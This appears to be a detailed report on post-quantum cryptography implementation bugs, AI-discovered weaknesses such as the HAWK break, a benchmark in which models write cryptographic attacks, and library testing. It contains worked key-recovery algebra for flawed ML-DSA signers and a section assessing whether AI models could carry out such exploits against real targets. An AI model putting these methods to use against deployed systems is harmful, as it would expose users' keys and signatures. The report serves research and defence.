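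| Surrounding code, post-quantum | wolfSSL: incomplete fix for the key-share bug (CVE-2026-7531) | Low | Duong of Calif.io and Anthropic, no model named |
| Surrounding code, older schemes | wolfSSL: missing digest checks for ECDSA certificates (CVE-2026-5194) | Critical | Carlini, with Mythos Preview |
| Surrounding code, older schemes | OpenSSL: CMS message overwrites memory (CVE-2025-15467) | High | AISLE's system |

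## From a bug to a forged signature or a stolen key

A bug in signing software is fatal if it lets an attacker work out the private key from public signatures. Counting equations and unknowns often shows whether it does. An ML-DSA-44 signature contains z = cs + y, which gives 1,024 equations, one per coefficient. The attacker knows z and c, but the secret s and the mask y each have 1,024 unknown coefficients. Each further signature adds 1,024 equations but also a fresh mask with 1,024 unknowns, so the attacker is always 1,024 equations short.

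The public key supplies more equations, but these are noisy. Even Anthropic's theoretical quantum attack on the underlying mathematics falls far short of compromising ML-DSA at its standard settings, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. A bug that makes the masks predictable or repetitive removes unknowns, so the attacker can collect enough equations to solve for the secret key.

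### The Dilithium 1.0 bug

Both official Dilithium programs of 2017 had a bug of this kind. They overwrote a variable before using it. Peter Pessl reported the bug to the designers, and Lyubashevsky (2018) announced it in *OFFICIAL COMMENT* on 2 January 2018.

Bernstein traces the mistake to the order of a few lines. The program cut a stream of random bytes into 20-bit integers, two at a time, and stored each one in the same variable. It extracted both integers before using either, so the second replaced the first and the program used it twice. It should have used the first before extracting the second. If the stream contained 12, 7, 30 and 4, the program built the mask from 7, 7, 4 and 4. A compiler could in principle warn that the program never uses the first value, but GCC 12 did not, even with extra warnings switched on.

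The designers published corrected software with new known-answer files. The old answers had come from the faulty program, so a correct program would have failed a test against them.

### Two signatures reveal the secret

A small example shows how the repetition reveals the secret. It uses polynomials with two coefficients instead of 256 and, as before, remainders after division by 17. In every product, x² becomes −1. ML-DSA has a similar rule, x²⁵⁶ = −1, which keeps products to 256 coefficients.

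Let the secret be s = 1 + 2x. For the first signature, the challenge is c = x, so cs = x + 2x² = −2 + x. The faulty program draws the mask 5 + 5x, with the same number in both places, and releases z = 3 + 6x. The attacker sees c and z. They write the secret as s₀ + s₁x and call the repeated mask number m. Multiplying the secret by x gives −s₁ + s₀x, so the two coefficients of z give two equations:

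3 = −s₁ + m
6 = s₀ + m

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels the mask and leaves s₀ + s₁ = 3. With a correct mask, the two equations would contain different unknown numbers, and subtracting them would reveal nothing useful.

For the second signature, the challenge is c = 1 and the mask is 7 + 7x, so z = 8 + 9x:

8 = s₀ + m
9 = s₁ + m

Here m is the new mask number. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s₀ − s₁ = −1. Adding this to s₀ + s₁ = 3 gives 2s₀ = 2, so s₀ is 1 and s₁ is 2. If both challenges had been x, the second signature would only have repeated the first result, and the attacker would have needed a third signature.

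In ML-DSA-44, the secret consists of four polynomials with 256 coefficients each. A mask with the Dilithium bug has 128 pairs of equal coefficients in each polynomial, so one signature gives 128 equations per polynomial that do not contain the mask. Bernstein counts 256 equations from two signatures for the 256 unknowns in each polynomial. The four polynomials do not mix, so the attacker can solve four systems of this size instead of one with 1,024 equations and 1,024 unknowns.

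His program takes a shortcut. It splits each secret polynomial into its even powers, S, and its odd powers, T. Each signature then gives one equation, F₁S + G₁T = H₁ for the first and F₂S + G₂T = H₂ for the second, in which the attacker knows everything except S and T. The school formula for two equations in two unknowns still works when polynomials replace the numbers:

S = (H₁G₂ − H₂G₁) / (F₁G₂ − F₂G₁)

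The divisor, which is 2 in the small example, depends only on the two challenges, so the program inverts it once and reuses the inverse for all four polynomials. Bernstein ran the program against 50 randomly generated keys and broke every one, using two signatures per key. Each key took under a second, and he expects a version in C to take less than a thousandth of that time.

### From the secret to a forgery

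The attacker now has s, but the private key also contains the errors from the noisy equations and the low-order digits that the public key leaves out. An honest signer uses both to compute the hints that correct the verifier's rounding.

A forger can find the hints another way. They choose a message, draw a fresh mask, compute the challenge and calculate z with the stolen s. Then they run the verifier's calculation and set a hint wherever the high part of the result differs from the one they hashed. *Shall Destroy, Did Not*, a write-up of a flaw in wolfSSL's ML-DSA code, explains why this works for ML-DSA-44. The two values differ by at most 159,822, which is less than one rounding step of 190,464, so their high parts differ by at most one step, which a hint can correct. The extra work is about one matrix-vector multiplication, and Bernstein's program forged each signature in under a second.

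Cryptographers call this a universal forgery, because the attacker can sign any message. In an existential forgery, the attacker gets a valid signature on some message the owner never signed, but may not be able to choose which message.

### Repeating the whole mask

Bernstein's second demonstration reuses one mask for different messages, as Sony did with the secret random number in the PlayStation 3's signatures. Suppose the signer with the secret s = 1 + 2x uses the mask 5 + 9x twice. The challenge x gives z = 3 + 10x, and the challenge 1 gives z = 6 + 11x. Subtracting the second z from the first cancels the mask and leaves −3 − x, which equals (x − 1)s. Multiplying both sides by −1 − x gives 2 + 4x = 2s, so s = 1 + 2x.

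The attack doesn't work on every pair of signatures. A signer that discards a result tries again with the next mask, so two signatures share a mask only if they needed the same number of attempts, which happened roughly 80% of the time in Bernstein's experiments. When the numbers differ, the mask the attacker calculates from the supposed secret contains numbers that are too large, so the attacker knows to try another signature. An attacker who can time the signer even approximately can choose signatures that took the same number of attempts.

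The same counting applies to other mistakes with the mask:

| Mistake | Mask-free equations for each polynomial | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring coefficients are equal | 128 from each signature | 2 |
| Every second coefficient is predictable | 128 from each signature | 2 |
| Every message gets the same mask | 256 from each matching pair | 2, sometimes more |
| The whole mask is predictable | 256 from each signature | 1 |

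Bernstein wrote attack programs for the first and third. Both attack ML-DSA software that he had altered, not a library that anyone uses, as critics pointed out. On a TLS standards mailing list, Valsorda replied that Bernstein had found one severe bug, in a program from 2017, and invented three that resemble it. He argued that any known-answer test for signing would catch all four. Kobeissi (2026), who had reported flaws in the ML-DSA code of libcrux, agreed that better known-answer tests were the right response. The cryptographer Sophie Schmieg added that elliptic-curve signatures have the same weakness, and that ML-DSA is better protected because it derives its masks from both a stored secret and fresh randomness. Mattsson, of the telecoms company Ericsson, agreed with Valsorda and Schmieg.

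An attacker who finds one of these bugs can forge signatures within seconds. The critics are right that known-answer tests with correct answers would expose the bugs if developers ran them, but their objection concerns only how often such a bug reaches users.

### Leaks of a single bit

Some flaws reveal only a little about each mask, such as whether one of its coefficients was below 64. That bit helps an attacker only when the released value z, which is the mask coefficient plus the secret's contribution cs, is close to 64. Suppose the attacker knows that cs is always between -10 and 10. If z = 65 and the mask coefficient was below 64, cs must be at least 2. If z = 100, the mask coefficient must have been at least 90, so the leaked bit adds nothing.

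Each informative signature gives a rough equation for the secret. With enough of these equations, the attacker can fit the secret to the data, as one fits a line through noisy measurements, and round the result to whole numbers. An earlier attack needed about half a million such equations for ML-DSA-44. Schubert, Paskarbeit and colleagues (2026), in *Descent into Broken Trust*, reduce the number to between 1,500 and 35,000, although the attacker has to collect more signatures than that to find the informative ones. Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann (2026) of Germany's federal office for information security report in *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* that even a very noisy leaked bit can be enough if the attacker has many signatures.

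The danger of such a leak therefore depends on how often the owner signs. A busy server could produce 1,500 signatures in minutes, while a company that signs one software update a month would take 125 years. The Dilithium bug would endanger both, because an attacker needs only two signatures to exploit it.

### Bugs that give an attacker less

Other bugs do not help an attacker recover the key. One in RustCrypto's ML-DSA package let an attacker turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. A signature lists the positions of its hints, and the standard requires each position to be larger than the one before. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24850*, the original code checked this correctly, but a later change replaced "<" with "<=", so the verifier also accepted repeated positions. The lists 3, 7, 12 and 3, 7, 7, 12 mark the same places, so the verifier would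 accept a signature with either one.

Cryptographers call this malleability. It doesn't let the attacker sign a new message, and ECDSA signatures have always allowed it. It matters when a system treats a signature as a unique label. For example, a payment service that recognises repeated payments by their signatures might process an altered copy as a new payment.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes two departures from the ML-DSA standard in libcrux's verifier. They reportedly led to malleability and what Bernstein calls "consensus violation", in which some verifiers accept a signature that others reject. Such a disagreement could split a network of computers that must keep identical records, but it would not help anyone impersonate a website.

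Malformed keys are usually even less useful to an attacker. An oversized number in an ML-KEM public key can make a connection fail, and CIRCL's missing check gave an attacker no new capabilities.

Failures can still do harm without revealing a secret. A byte-order mistake in libcrux caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the part of the app that keeps replacing a conversation's keys. Lee, Lim and Yoon (2026) audited eight ML-DSA libraries in *When Removing Reductions Goes Wrong* and found the overflow bug mentioned earlier, which was in wolfSSL's memory-saving version. The bug could also make signing fail, so an attacker who could trigger it at will could stop a device from signing.

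In the mildest cases, an attacker has no known way to trigger the bug. A fast version of libcrux's ML-DSA code did not fully reduce some numbers before a transform, which could make some internal functions stop with an error. But the maintainers knew of no input to key generation, signing or verification that would trigger this error, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-40733 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026).

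### Which steps a model could carry out

To exploit a bug like Dilithium's, a model would have to spot it, derive the equations, write a program that solves them and collect signatures from the target.

Bernstein thinks a reviewer who studied the faulty Dilithium lines would easily spot the mistake, but he doubts that much Dilithium code gets such careful review. Agents can read all of it. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 found nearly all the logic errors when it knew which rule the code broke, and the rule here, that the coefficients of the mask must be independent, is short. But none of those errors was in cryptographic code, and the ML-DSA bugs that Claude found for Valsorda had made his tests fail, whereas the Dilithium bug caused no such failures.

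An attacker might not need the source code. Running Bernstein's attack on two public signatures takes about a second and shows whether the signer has this particular bug. He describes this as a quick test for libraries, and it would work equally well for an attacker targeting a product whose code is secret. But it would miss the other patterns in the table, which need their own equations.

The derivation tolerates fewer errors. *KryptoPilot* (2026), which presents an agent for the cryptographic puzzles in hacking competitions, warns that a minor error in a derivation or a parameter can invalidate an entire exploit. A wrong sign in the small example would have produced a wrong secret. But the model would detect the error quickly, because the correct secret has only coefficients between −2 and 2, and any verifier can check the forged signature. It could then correct the derivation and try again.

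Current models can easily do the algebra, which consists of subtracting and dividing polynomials. This is far easier than devising a new attack on a weakened version of AES, which Anthropic reports Claude has done. Because Bernstein has published his programs, a newer model might reproduce this attack from memory. A bug with an unfamiliar pattern would better test whether a model can derive an attack for itself.

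Writing the solver is probably the easiest step. Bernstein used Sage, free mathematical software that already handles this kind of arithmetic, and his complete version of ML-DSA takes 699 lines. An agent could put the same bug into its own copy of a library, generate test keys, and check the solver's results against the known secrets as often as needed, without contacting the target.

How hard it is to collect signatures depends more on the bug than on the model. Signatures are public, and a web server with an ML-DSA certificate would sign part of each full TLS handshake, so two visits would supply enough signatures for the Dilithium attack without looking suspicious. Exploiting a single-bit leak might require many thousands of connections, which the server's owner could notice, and the attacker would also need a way to observe the leaked bit. Some leaks require physical access to the device,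 which a model working over a network does not have.

Each of the four steps looks within reach of the best models if the bug needs only two signatures. But the evidence comes from separate tests, and the exploit benchmarks described earlier leave out the last step. Anthropic states that Mythos Preview found and exploited vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, but its published findings do not include a private key recovered from ML-DSA signatures.

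### Public attacks on deployed code

As of June 2026, Bernstein had found no public demonstration of fast forgery that exploited any of the announced flaws in Dilithium or ML-DSA software. One of the eight CVEs he reviewed came with a working attack, but it required a day of direct physical inspection of the target device.

The nearest public case is in *Shall Destroy, Did Not*, an April 2026 write-up that doesn't mention AI. After signing a message, wolfSSL released a block of working memory without erasing the secret polynomials in it, although the ML-DSA standard requires software to destroy such data. Other code in the same process could receive that block when it allocated memory, read the secret and forge signatures. The demonstration worked on three versions of Linux and on macOS, even after the program had wiped its main copy of the private key. The compiled wolfSSL library then accepted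 a forged signature.

This was a complete forgery against real library code, but the attacker already had to be running code inside the signing program, for example as a plug-in. wolfSSL fixed the flaw in version 5.9.1 but declined to assign a CVE, because it considered the flaw a bug that an attacker could exploit only with another vulnerability. That is reasonable for most programs, since code in the same process can often read the key directly. The flaw matters more in a program that restricts what its plug-ins can read, or has a second bug that exposes released memory.

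Public attacks on ML-KEM have gone further and recovered private keys. The attack on wolfSSL's incomplete ML-KEM-1024 comparison and the KyberSlash attacks both did this without needing code inside the victim's program, though the researchers attacked only their own test systems. A criminal who did the same to a server with a long-lived ML-KEM key could decrypt any earlier messages to that key that they had recorded, unless a second scheme also protected those messages.

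## When the flaw is in the scheme itself

wolfSSL's users could close the hole in its ML-KEM-1024 comparison by installing version 5.9.2. No such update can remove a flaw in a scheme, because every library that follows the specification correctly contains it. The tests described so far would not reveal it either, since two correct libraries agree with each other and match the stored answers even if the mathematics is unsound. The designers have to enlarge the keys, change the mathematics or give up the scheme, and users must then replace their keys as well as their software. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, point out that such a break can also undo the security of past systems.

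### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw of this kind in HAWK, a signature scheme. Two months earlier, NIST had advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of its search for additional post-quantum signatures. HAWK was the only one based on lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners on squared paper. Two arrows describe that grid if adding and subtracting copies of them reaches every point. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) do this, and so do the longer arrows (5, 3) and (3, 2). HAWK's private key amounts to a set of short arrows. The public key gives only the lengths of some long arrows and the angles between them. For (5, 3) and (3, 2), it would contain the squared lengths, 34 and 13, and the number 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21, which determines the angle when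 combined with the lengths.

An attacker has to combine the long arrows into short ones. For example, twice the first arrow minus three times the second gives a short arrow. Its squared length, calculated from the public numbers, is 4 × 34 − 12 × 21 + 9 × 13 = 1. With two arrows, finding such a combination takes a few tries. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed sizes, has 1,024 arrows, and the work grows exponentially with the number of arrows.

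A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that leaves the grid unchanged. On squared paper, one symmetry keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second. An attacker who knew how this symmetry acted on the long arrows could add (5, 3) to its mirror image, (5, −3), and get (10, 0). The second coordinate cancels, so the attacker could search each direction separately. HAWK's coordinates are the coefficients of polynomials, and the symmetry that Claude used replaces x with −x. This flips the sign of the coefficients of only the odd powers, which splits the coordinates into two equal groups.

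The public key hides which directions those are. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry would roughly halve the dimension of the problem, but they knew of none that an attacker could find in HAWK. Claude showed that the missing information is a short arrow in a smaller lattice that anyone can compute from the public key. The attack on HAWK-512 then needs searches in 257 dimensions, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

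According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several agents shared a sandbox containing published papers, Python and Sage. Their human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Two agents investigated the key idea; one rejected it as infeasible and the other found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

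Anthropic puts the cost of recovering a HAWK-256 key at 2³⁸ operations, down from 2⁶⁴, which is about 67 million times less work. HAWK-256 is a practice target that the designers never proposed for use. The attack recovered working signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* notes that the technical paper's main table does not contain the pair 2⁶⁴ and 2³⁸, and recommends citing its figures for the proposed sizes instead:

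| Size | Cost before | Cost after, at most | Cost after, by the designers' own method of estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | about 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

The researchers did not try to break either of these sizes. The attack is specific to HAWK and does not apply to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or Falcon.

### A second attack and the withdrawal

Hengyi Luo posted a separate attack on NIST's public forum and credited it to GPT-5.6 working with minimal human guidance. An anonymous preprint of the attack, dated 17 July, appeared 11 days before Anthropic's announcement. The attack uses different mathematics and is weaker, since breaking HAWK-512 would still require a search in 385 dimensions. But the discovery of a weakness in the same scheme by a competitor's model makes the HAWK result harder to dismiss as one company's publicity.

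Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack in June, and they helped verify it. They could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. They could also have tried a different kind of polynomial. Instead they withdrew the scheme, and NIST's status page recorded the withdrawal before the end of July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). No product had to change because nobody had deployed HAWK.

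Human reviewers have also broken candidates late in the review process, as Castryck and Decru did with SIKE in 2022. SIKE's users sent each other extra points on elliptic curves along with the curves, and the attack used those points to work out the secret. SIKE fared worse than HAWK because the attack recovered keys of a size its designers had proposed for real use. A scheme that has survived several rounds of review may therefore still contain a fatal flaw.

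### Finding takes a week, checking takes a month

Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether the recovered key signs messages. Claude's other main result of July, an attack on a shortened version of AES-128, was much harder to check. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview found a faster attack on seven rounds in about a week, but two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

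The attack avoids guessing one of the nine key bytes that an earlier attack guessed, and Anthropic calculates that it runs 200 to 800 times faster. But the attacker must still get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. Once time is rebalanced against data, the overall complexity falls only from 2⁹⁹ to about 2⁹⁶, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*.

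Cryptographers on NIST's forum quickly turned to this problem. Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that anyone who publishes an attack found with AI should include a computer-checked proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Daniel Apon called for a shared standard for judging such claims, because reviewers will otherwise have too many to read.

### CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, built a benchmark that needs no human judge. An agent receives a scheme's source code and writes an attack program. A separate program holds the keys and answers only the queries that a real attacker could make. This second program then reruns the attack with fresh keys. In games that an attacker could win half the time by guessing, the attack must win at least 17 of 20, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand tries.

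The benchmark has 191 tasks, most of them losing entries from four NIST competitions, including 63 post-quantum schemes. Practical attacks are known for 49 of the schemes. For the other 142, the researchers also made weakened versions at three levels of difficulty, for example with shorter keys or fewer rounds. Each model had two attempts at a task and needed to succeed only once:

| Model | Known practical attack | Weakened, easy | Weakened, hard | No known practical attack, full strength |
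|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because only two of the 14 schemes that the models broke at full strength had a flaw in the design. In ten of the others, the models exploited a mistake in the program that the designers had submitted.

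One was SpoC, a method for encrypting data on small devices. When SpoC-128 receives an empty message with no accompanying data, it skips its first scrambling step. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that, in this case, two well-chosen queries reveal the cipher's whole internal state. The scrambling is reversible, so an attacker can run it backwards to recover the key.

The other was KINDI, a post-quantum key-agreement scheme whose designers had left out the re-encryption check that protects ML-KEM. They had published a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key, which would have made the check unnecessary. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. A slightly altered ciphertext could produce the same shared key, and the model worked out the private key by observing which alterations left the shared key unchanged. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had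 published either flaw before.

Two more schemes broke because their specifications left something out. LIMA's specification didn't require programmers to reject numbers that were too large, so an attacker could write the same ciphertext in two ways, and all five models exploited this. A programmer could follow LIMA's specification and still produce insecure code, whereas a library that omits ML-KEM's range check departs from the standard.

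Models may remember the published attacks on the 49 schemes in the first column. To test for this, the researchers included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme for which an attack was published in May 2026, after the models' reported training data ended. The test assumed that the signer had misused AIMer by combining one secret with many different public values. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 recovered the secret when they could request unlimited values, and Mythos 5 recovered it with a limit of 25. None of them reproduced the published paper's main method, which suggests that they worked out their attacks themselves.

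No model broke SIKE, even though the attack had been public since 2022. On most of the tasks they failed, the models identified the right weakness but ran out of time before producing a working program. The scores probably understate what the best models can do now, because stronger ones have appeared since and safeguards prevented the researchers from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

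On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from unreleased Claude models. The main one concerns the kind of mathematics that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Its title begins *Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices*, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

The paper is about structured lattices. If every coefficient in the noisy equations described earlier were a separate random number, a system of 768 equations in 768 unknowns would need 589,824 of them. ML-KEM-768 instead groups the unknowns into three polynomials of 256 coefficients each and generates all the equations' coefficients from nine other polynomials, which contain 2,304 numbers in total. In a smaller example where x² is replaced by −1, multiplying a + bx by 3 + 5x gives (3a − 5b) + (5a + 3b)x, so the numbers 3 and 5 supply all four coefficients. This regularity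 keeps the keys short but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

*Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a range of lattice problems that differ in the number and length of their polynomials. Ring-LWE uses a single long polynomial, while Module-LWE, which ML-KEM uses, has several shorter ones. If each polynomial shrinks to a single number, the lattice is unstructured.

Anthropic's quantum algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the polynomials get longer. But slower growth makes an attack faster only once the polynomials are long enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for polynomials with n coefficients, and a new quasi-polynomial one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)⁴. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. They take the same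 number of steps at n = 65,536, and the new attack is faster only beyond that.

The real algorithm is also far slower than existing attacks at the sizes in use. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group and published an assessment the same day as the papers. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the group found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards.

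The group also noted that the threat grows only if designers seek more security by using longer polynomials. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead use more polynomials, each with 256 coefficients. The secret has two polynomials in ML-KEM-512, three in ML-KEM-768 and four in ML-KEM-1024.

Anthropic found no faster attack that ordinary computers could run against mainstream lattice schemes, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the four papers also show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work.

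In April 2024, Yilei Chen published an earlier quantum algorithm that could have undermined lattice-based cryptography in general, but experts found an error after eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Anthropic published its main claims with proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports. This rules out a mistake like Chen's in the proved theorems. But Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, cautions that a verified proof does not settle what a theorem means for security. To determine that, cryptographers have to estimate the resources the attack would need at real key sizes.

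### How much margin ML-KEM and ML-DSA have left

NIST intends ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, ML-KEM-768 as AES-192 and ML-KEM-1024 as AES-256. FIPS 203 recommends ML-KEM-768 as the default because of its large security margin. Anthropic's algorithm does not reduce the security margin of any of the three, because it requires more computation than the attacks that cryptographers had already considered.

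Vadim Lyubashevsky, who announced the Dilithium bug in 2018 and now leads IBM's cryptography research group, was in the review group. He recommends that organisations keep adopting NIST's standards and choose the highest security level their applications can support. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the attack needs resources far beyond any realistic future computer, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

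Cryptographers are less certain about the long term. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group expects improvements to the attack soon, and Biometric Update reports that these could change the group's assessment. The improvements would matter if they made the attack more efficient at 256 coefficients, and not only for enormous polynomials.

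IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. The computation they require grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. They build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles in less than exponential time. The review group treats these attacks as distinct from Anthropic's result.

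Five months earlier, in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026), Bernstein had disputed an argument for using ML-KEM without an elliptic-curve scheme alongside it. The argument was that, at the sizes in use, no known attack exploiting the lattices' module structure outperforms general-purpose methods. Anthropic's algorithm doesn't contradict that claim, because it is slower than those methods at those sizes. But it shows that the structure can help an attacker in principle, which weakens the case for relying on ML-KEM alone.

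The review group recommends hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, and urges NIST to standardise a wider range of schemes even if they are less efficient. NIST already has some alternatives, including the hash-based SLH-DSA. It has also selected HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM in case someone breaks lattice-based cryptography.

Returning to RSA and elliptic curves would make matters worse, because a quantum computer could break them with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack needs. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced weaknesses in older cryptography on 5 December.

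Anthropic says it tested whether the algorithm could threaten deployed schemes and found that it could not. Outsiders cannot judge how reassuring this is without knowing how much work its models did. The review group has therefore asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which schemes withstood the attempts and how much effort they spent on each.

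## How defenders can test and prove post-quantum code

Maintainers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA libraries can check that their code does what the standards require, though they can't repair a flaw in the mathematics. They can compare the code's output with known answers or with that of other libraries, and for some parts of the code they can prove that the output is right for every possible input. A library can pass all of these checks and still contain a vulnerability that none of them covers.

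### NIST's validation tests

NIST runs official known-answer tests for organisations that want it to validate their software. Its server sends inputs to the software and checks the results it returns. *ACVP ML-KEM JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) describes the tests for ML-KEM. The server supplies the seeds for key generation and the random values for encapsulation, so each test has only one right answer. For decapsulation, it sends both valid ciphertexts and randomly altered ones, and the software should return the substitute key for the altered ones.

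These tests expose most arithmetic mistakes, because a wrong constant usually changes every result. They are less likely to expose mistakes in the final comparison in decapsulation. Code like wolfSSL's, which ignored only the last 32 bytes of the ciphertext, still passes a test that alters the ciphertext in many places, because it detects the changes in the other bytes.

Two more tests, for malformed keys, are optional, because NIST's server tests only the functions that developers register. For the public-key check, the server sends some keys that contain a number above the permitted range. For the private-key check, it alters the public key's hash, which is stored in the private key. NIST added both checks after the original tests, and OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, lists adding them to its own tests as unresolved. *Roughly one in twelve*, by an engineer who publishes as bshastry,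 found that neither CIRCL nor the Go standard library had registered for the public-key check.

The private-key check would have exposed the gap in BoringSSL, which loaded the stored hash without recomputing it. But neither check would have exposed the gap in CIRCL. That gap affects only the copy of the public key inside a private key, and the official test changes only the hash there. Valsorda publishes a more thorough set of malformed public keys, covering every value from 3,329 to 4,095 and every position. According to bshastry, the automatic tests of CIRCL and Go did not include this set.

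NIST's server can't test whether a program erases its secrets or uses good random numbers, and it doesn't send keys of the wrong length. Its tests therefore didn't cover the ten-byte key share that corrupted memory in wolfSSL's clients.

### Comparing five ML-KEM libraries

In April 2026, bshastry ran a differential test of BoringSSL, CIRCL, Go's standard library, libcrux and mlkem-native. One test program gave the libraries the same inputs, supplied by a fuzzer, and compared their outputs byte by byte. About 181 million comparisons found no mismatches in key generation from a seed, encapsulation or decapsulation. Given the same public key and randomness, Go's library, libcrux and mlkem-native produced identical ciphertexts.

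The only disagreement was over loading private keys, because CIRCL accepted some that Go's library rejected. To demonstrate this, bshastry took a genuine CIRCL private key, changed the first number of the public key inside it to 3,329, and recomputed the stored hash to match. CIRCL loaded the altered key. Its hash check didn't prevent this because anyone who can change the key can also replace the hash.

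The BoringSSL gap was found by reading its code alongside Go's, not by the fuzzer. FIPS 203 can be read as requiring either that the loading function reject a private key with the wrong hash, or that the program make sure a key is sound before using it, for example by generating the key itself. BoringSSL's maintainer preferred the second reading.

Comparing libraries can't reveal a mistake they all share. To reduce this risk for one step, bshastry calculated the substitute key directly from the formula in FIPS 203 for 10,000 random invalid ciphertexts. The results from Go and BoringSSL matched the calculated key every time.

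Some functions have so few possible inputs that a program can try them all, which is as conclusive as a proof. ML-KEM compresses the numbers in a ciphertext, which involves dividing by 3,329. For some sizes, CIRCL instead multiplies by 315 and drops the last 20 bits, which amounts to dividing by about 3,328.8. According to a comment in its code, the division is not exact for all inputs. To check whether this matters, *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* (bshastry, 2026) ran all 19,767 possible inputs for compression and decompression through CIRCL's code, Go's code and an exact formula. All three always agreed, because the error is too small to change the rounded result.

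### What the first comparison missed

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the program and varies it further. The fuzzer in the first campaign could follow only code written in Go, but BoringSSL, libcrux and mlkem-native ran as compiled C or C++. For those three, it could track little more than the hundred or so lines that passed inputs to the libraries and compared the results. It stopped finding new paths within the first minute of each three-minute run, then sent essentially random inputs. Most of the 181 million comparisons therefore probably repeated the same few paths through the libraries.

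In the final part of the series, bshastry describes a second version that tracked which branches ran inside those three libraries. It made 77.7 million comparisons in a series of short runs, then about 1.47 billion in 24 hours on a machine rented for roughly €3. The libraries still agreed on all the main operations. The tests reached 90% of the lines in mlkem-native's ML-KEM files, and most of the rest could not run in that configuration. They reached about 60% in the other two libraries, mainly because the remaining lines serve other key sizes.

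This is much better evidence that the libraries contain no common mistakes in ML-KEM-768. But a bug that affected one input in a trillion would have had only about a 0.15% chance of appearing during the longer run. The comparison also can't detect timing leaks.

The longer run recorded 25,461 disagreements over malformed private keys. In every case, BoringSSL rejected a key containing numbers that were too large, while mlkem-native accepted it. Like CIRCL, mlkem-native and libcrux check only the stored hash when they validate a private key. A company that moved a malformed key from one library to another might be unable to load it, but this isn't a vulnerability.

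An earlier comparison of ML-DSA libraries had the same weakness. It ran about 16 million tests on CIRCL, BoringSSL and mldsa-native (a sister project of mlkem-native) but barely reached the C code. *Cross-checking the post-quantum signature behind the web* (bshastry, 2026) reports that rebuilding the comparison raised coverage of mldsa-native's main signing file from 39% to 69%, and that the libraries did not disagree.

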